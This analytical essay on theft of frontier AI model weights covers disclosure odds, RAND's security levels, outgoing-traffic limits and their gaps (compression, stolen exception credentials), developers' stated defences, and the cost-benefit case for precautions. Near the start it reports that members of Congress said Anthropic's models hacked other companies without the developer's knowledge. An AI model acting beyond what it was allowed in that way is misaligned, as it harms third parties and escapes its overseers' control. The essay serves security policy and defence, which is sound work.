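A theft becomes public only if someone detects it and someone discloses it, and both steps have failed before. The Chimera intruders spent more than two years in the chip maker NXP's network before an outside company noticed, and OpenAI's executives chose not to announce the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's employee forum.

Developers have missed things more recently too. In August 2026, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic that its models had hacked other companies without its knowledge in three incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's own report, describes another incident in which contractors obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about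 it, but by then the model had been reachable for about two weeks. The contractors did not get the weights, and a terabyte of data leaving the network should be easier to notice than a few people's questions to a model, so these failures are only a rough guide to whether a developer would miss a weight theft.

Suppose again, as an invented figure, that one theft in five becomes public, perhaps because developers detect half of all thefts and the public hears about 40 percent of those. A single theft would stay secret 80 percent of the time, but the chance that five thefts all stayed secret would be only

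0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Silence is therefore stronger evidence against frequent theft than against a single theft. But the calculation overstates this evidence because it assumes that the five thefts are independent, and an intruder who can evade a developer's monitoring once can probably do so again. Silence about 2026 is also weaker evidence than silence about 2024, since employees and officials often take a year or more to start talking.

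Chinese developers' behavior offers some indirect evidence about whether they have stolen weights. Alibaba allegedly used fake accounts to send Claude more than 151 million requests in three months. A company that had Claude's weights would not need those accounts, because it could generate as many answers as its chips allowed. If Anthropic's figures are right, Alibaba probably did not have the weights of the models it was querying. This doesn't rule out theft by an intelligence service, which might keep a stolen model to itself.

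### What carries over from the known cases

| Feature of the known cases | Does it apply to frontier weights? |
|---|---|
| The thief had a motive | Yes, and the motive may be stronger |
| Intruders were patient | Yes: a developer's next model gives them a reason to come back |
| Insiders misused their access | Yes, although fewer employees need access to weights than to documents |
| Companies controlled internal access badly | Partly: Google's filters missed Linwei Ding's copied notes, but a developer can keep weights on a few guarded systems |
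| The secrets were small or scattered | No: the weights are a single, very large set of files |
| A stolen design needed a factory | No: the weights are a finished product, but running them takes chips |

Officials have recently given more public signs of a motive for stealing model weights. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure. If he believes that, he would probably like a copy of each, if only to prepare China's defences. This is good evidence that the ministry follows these models closely, but not that it has tried to steal them.

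In December the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies threatened widely used encryption. According to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese news report, the agency said that a rival state could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data if it stole these discoveries or made them itself. This gives rival states a strong motive for espionage, but not necessarily for stealing weights, because a mathematical discovery might fit in a short document that spies could steal instead.

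The need for chips limits a thief less than it first appears. A model of one terabyte would fit in the memory of two servers with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips each:

2 × 8 × 80 gigabytes = 1.28 terabytes.

In the Nvidia case, reporters traced nearly 400 servers through Chinese loan filings. If each server had at least that much memory, together they could hold about 200 copies of the model. That is far too few to offer the model to the public, but it could be plenty for a team of government hackers.

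### Limits on outgoing traffic

The size of the weights gives developers a defence that Google did not have against Ding. Take a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, stored at one byte each. It occupies 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to send it out of a network depends on the speed of the connection:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

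8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

An intruder might finish at the higher speed before anyone investigates, but at the lower speed they have to stay hidden for three months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. A limit on total outgoing traffic also works against intruders whose methods nobody recognises, because the developer doesn't have to tell malicious traffic from ordinary traffic.

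Such a limit can be strict because customers mostly receive text, which takes up very little space. A server producing 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send 160,000 bits a second and take about 580 days to send a terabyte. But a thousand such servers could send a terabyte in about 14 hours. Developers therefore need to limit traffic from each group of machines that holds the weights, as well as the company's total traffic.

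The defence has gaps. Developers have legitimate reasons to copy weights between data centres, so some people must be able to make exceptions, and an intruder could steal their passwords. Someone with physical access could carry the weights out on a drive. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025 about protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which a limit at the data centre would not protect. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports compressing models by well over 16 times, which would shorten any transfer and weaken a traffic limit. The defence also does little to protect training methods.

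### The RAND framework

Much of the current thinking about protecting weights goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, in nine categories that range from tricking employees to a military takeover. It also divides attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A developer at a given level can probably stop the corresponding group and any weaker ones. The last column gives RAND's rough upper limits for an operation.

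| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
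| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

The table shows that the claim "a state could steal the weights" is incomplete unless it specifies how much effort the state would make. A state agency might treat a developer as one target among hundreds or assign a thousand people to it, and defences that stop the first kind of operation could fail against the second.

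The framework also estimates each group's chance of carrying out each attack. In RAND's (2024) example, an amateur has a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a developer's machine learning software, while the most capable state has a more than 80 percent chance. These are expert estimates, not success rates from real attacks, and exploiting one flaw is only one step in a theft. If a theft took four steps and each had an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the theft would succeed about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). A patient state could try again by another route, so its overall chance might be much higher.

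RAND presented the levels as guidelines, not enforceable rules. Later work has tried to make them more practical. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Nevo, proposed a national programme to reach the highest level. RAND researchers also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries get companies to follow security standards. They concluded that a government needs capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance and a way to enforce the requirements.

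*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into a draft standard. It sets out 43 security controls to supplement the US government's general catalogue, and aims for security against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates first on buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to plan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are taking part, including decision-makers at AI companies and data centre operators. Even if everything goes to plan, frontier developers will spend at least another year or two training models that a determined state might be able to steal.

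In a 2026 companion study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same approach to training methods. They identified 44 ways to steal these methods and defined five matching levels of protection. Most frontier developers may already take measures close to those at the lower levels.

### What developers say they can withstand

Anthropic is unusually explicit about the limits of its security. According to ai.rud.is's description of the August 2026 risk report, the company designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several software flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers. Its admission about itself is credible because it is embarrassing, but its claim about competitors is weaker evidence, since Anthropic can't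 inspect their systems and has some interest in making its own weakness look normal.

The report lists ten security measures, including limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also mentions weaknesses in six of the ten, but Anthropic removed the details from the public version. That is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders cannot judge how well the measures work.

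Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a higher goal for the industry: security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this goal regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reasonable point about pausing but a weaker excuse for not securing weights, since a developer can improve its security while it keeps training models.

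On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. A named source, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She might be one of the two unnamed people, so the story may have only two sources.

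The rating for Anthropic is consistent with the company's own report, because RAND's SL3 covers insiders and Anthropic excludes sophisticated ones. There is less evidence about OpenAI, because the news reports quote no similar admission from the company.

Other developers' published commitments vary. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. The recommendations don't show what its defences can stop now. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises RAND's measures only "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are good at certain dangerous tasks. That could be too late, because someone who had already stolen the model could keep improving the copy.

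### The case that the threat is understated

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who had warned the company's board about its security, made a widely read version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought American developers were working out the methods for building human-level AI and protecting those methods about as well as an ordinary start-up would. He concluded that China could get the methods first and the weights later.

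Aschenbrenner argued that the weights would matter most once a model could do the work of AI researchers. A thief could then run many copies of the model to develop the next one, starting from the same point as the company that built it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. Aschenbrenner's account of OpenAI's security draws on what he saw there, but his argument about the weights depends on a forecast that AI will automate AI research. Anthropic takes that possibility seriously enough to recommend SL4 for that situation.

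Gladstone AI, an American company that advises the government on AI security, went further in April 2025 and claimed to know of a theft. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, said they had learned from national security officials and data centre operators of an attack on a big American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, concluded that all leading AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese spying and sabotage.

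If the stolen "intellectual property" included model weights, this would be the most important case. But the Harrises did not identify the company or the attacker, and the phrase could mean anything from a maintenance manual to a model. They were also repeating what they had heard, and they published their report with parts removed. It is reasonable to believe someone told them about a theft, but their claim barely raises the probability that a state has frontier weights. Their general warning about weak defences has better support, because RAND's researchers and Anthropic reached similar conclusions, though the three may have consulted some of the same experts.

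Even without the Gladstone case, the absence of thefts from the public record is not very reassuring, because a leading developer admits that it can't reliably stop a capable state, and the public might well never hear about a successful theft. Anthropic also expects the danger to grow. According to ai.rud.is, the company thinks that attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences as models get better, and that blocking distillation makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

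### The case that it is overstated or misdirected

Rivals can make a lot of progress without stealing weights by reading published research, hiring experienced engineers, and buying or renting computing power. Chinese companies could lawfully buy or rent computing power abroad on a large scale until November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee describes Chinese models as near the frontier. A country that already has such models gains less from a theft than one starting from nothing, and a stolen model loses value when its developer releases a better one.

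How much this weakens the case for protecting weights depends on the gap between the best model a state already has and the best one it could steal. The gap may be small for ordinary business uses, but it could be large if a developer has held back a model because it is too good at hacking or designing weapons. A state would want that kind of model most.

Concern about weights could also draw attention away from easier ways to obtain a developer's technology. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview did not need its weights to use it, and distillation can transfer some of a model's skills to another model without them. In the known cases, people with legitimate access took documents far more often than anyone broke into a heavily guarded system, so a developer that protected its weights perfectly could still lose the methods used to produce them.

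Rosen said that better protection would slow work on the models, because it would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to find a model's faults. These drawbacks are a good reason to choose security measures carefully, but they don't justify ignoring the risk of theft.

Suspicion mostly harms people who have done nothing wrong. Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that some witnesses at a congressional hearing in June 2026 described decades of Chinese technology theft, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. These positions are compatible, and a measure aimed at a whole nationality would do nothing about a hacker in another country or an American recruited to spy.

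### Which precautions need strong evidence

One way to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile is to compare its cost with the loss it would be expected to prevent. It is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of a successful theft without the precaution, *r* is the share of thefts it would prevent, *L* is the loss from a theft and *C* is the cost of the precaution.

Suppose that a theft would cost a developer $2 billion, and that requiring two people to approve access to the weights would cost $5 million a year and prevent a fifth of thefts. The rule is worthwhile if the yearly chance of theft is above

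5 million ÷ (0.2 × 2 billion) = 1.25%.

Suppose the developer instead barred all foreign researchers, at a cost of $500 million a year in lost work, and this also prevented a fifth of thefts. The ban would be worthwhile only if the chance of theft were above 125 percent, which is impossible. All these figures are invented, and the ban would probably prevent less than a fifth of thefts.

The result changes if a stolen model could cause a $100 billion disaster, because the same ban would then be worthwhile at any probability above 2.5 percent. People who expect very large losses can therefore justify severe measures on weak evidence, which explains part of the disagreement about security. But they should also count the harm to the excluded researchers and ask whether a cheaper measure would work as well.

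| Precaution | Who bears the cost | How much evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights, two-person approval, hardware security keys and traffic limits | Mostly the developer | Little: these measures also help against criminals and careless employees |
| Monitoring how employees use the weights | Employees, who lose some privacy | Little, if it applies to everyone with access |
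| Independent security tests and government threat briefings | The developer and the government | Little |
| Isolating training systems from outside networks | Researchers, whose work slows down | More: it makes sense for models that would be especially dangerous in a thief's hands |
| Keeping research secret that developers would otherwise publish | Researchers everywhere, including those working on safety | Strong evidence that the particular result would help a rival more than its secrecy would harm others |
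| Investigating or dismissing an employee | That employee | Strong evidence of what the person did |
| Barring people because of their nationality | A large group, nearly all innocent | Very strong evidence that narrower measures can't work |

Most of the measures in the first row are not new. RAND (2024) recommended keeping weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running programmes to catch insiders. None of its priority measures was widely used then, although RAND thought developers could introduce all of them within a year. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would also address Anthropic's worry about acting alone, because competitors would face the same costs.

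The US government has already tried a measure like the one in the last row. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Officials may have had reasons they could not publish. But customers who send questions to a model don't receive its weights, so cutting off foreign customers would have done little to prevent weight theft, if that was the purpose.
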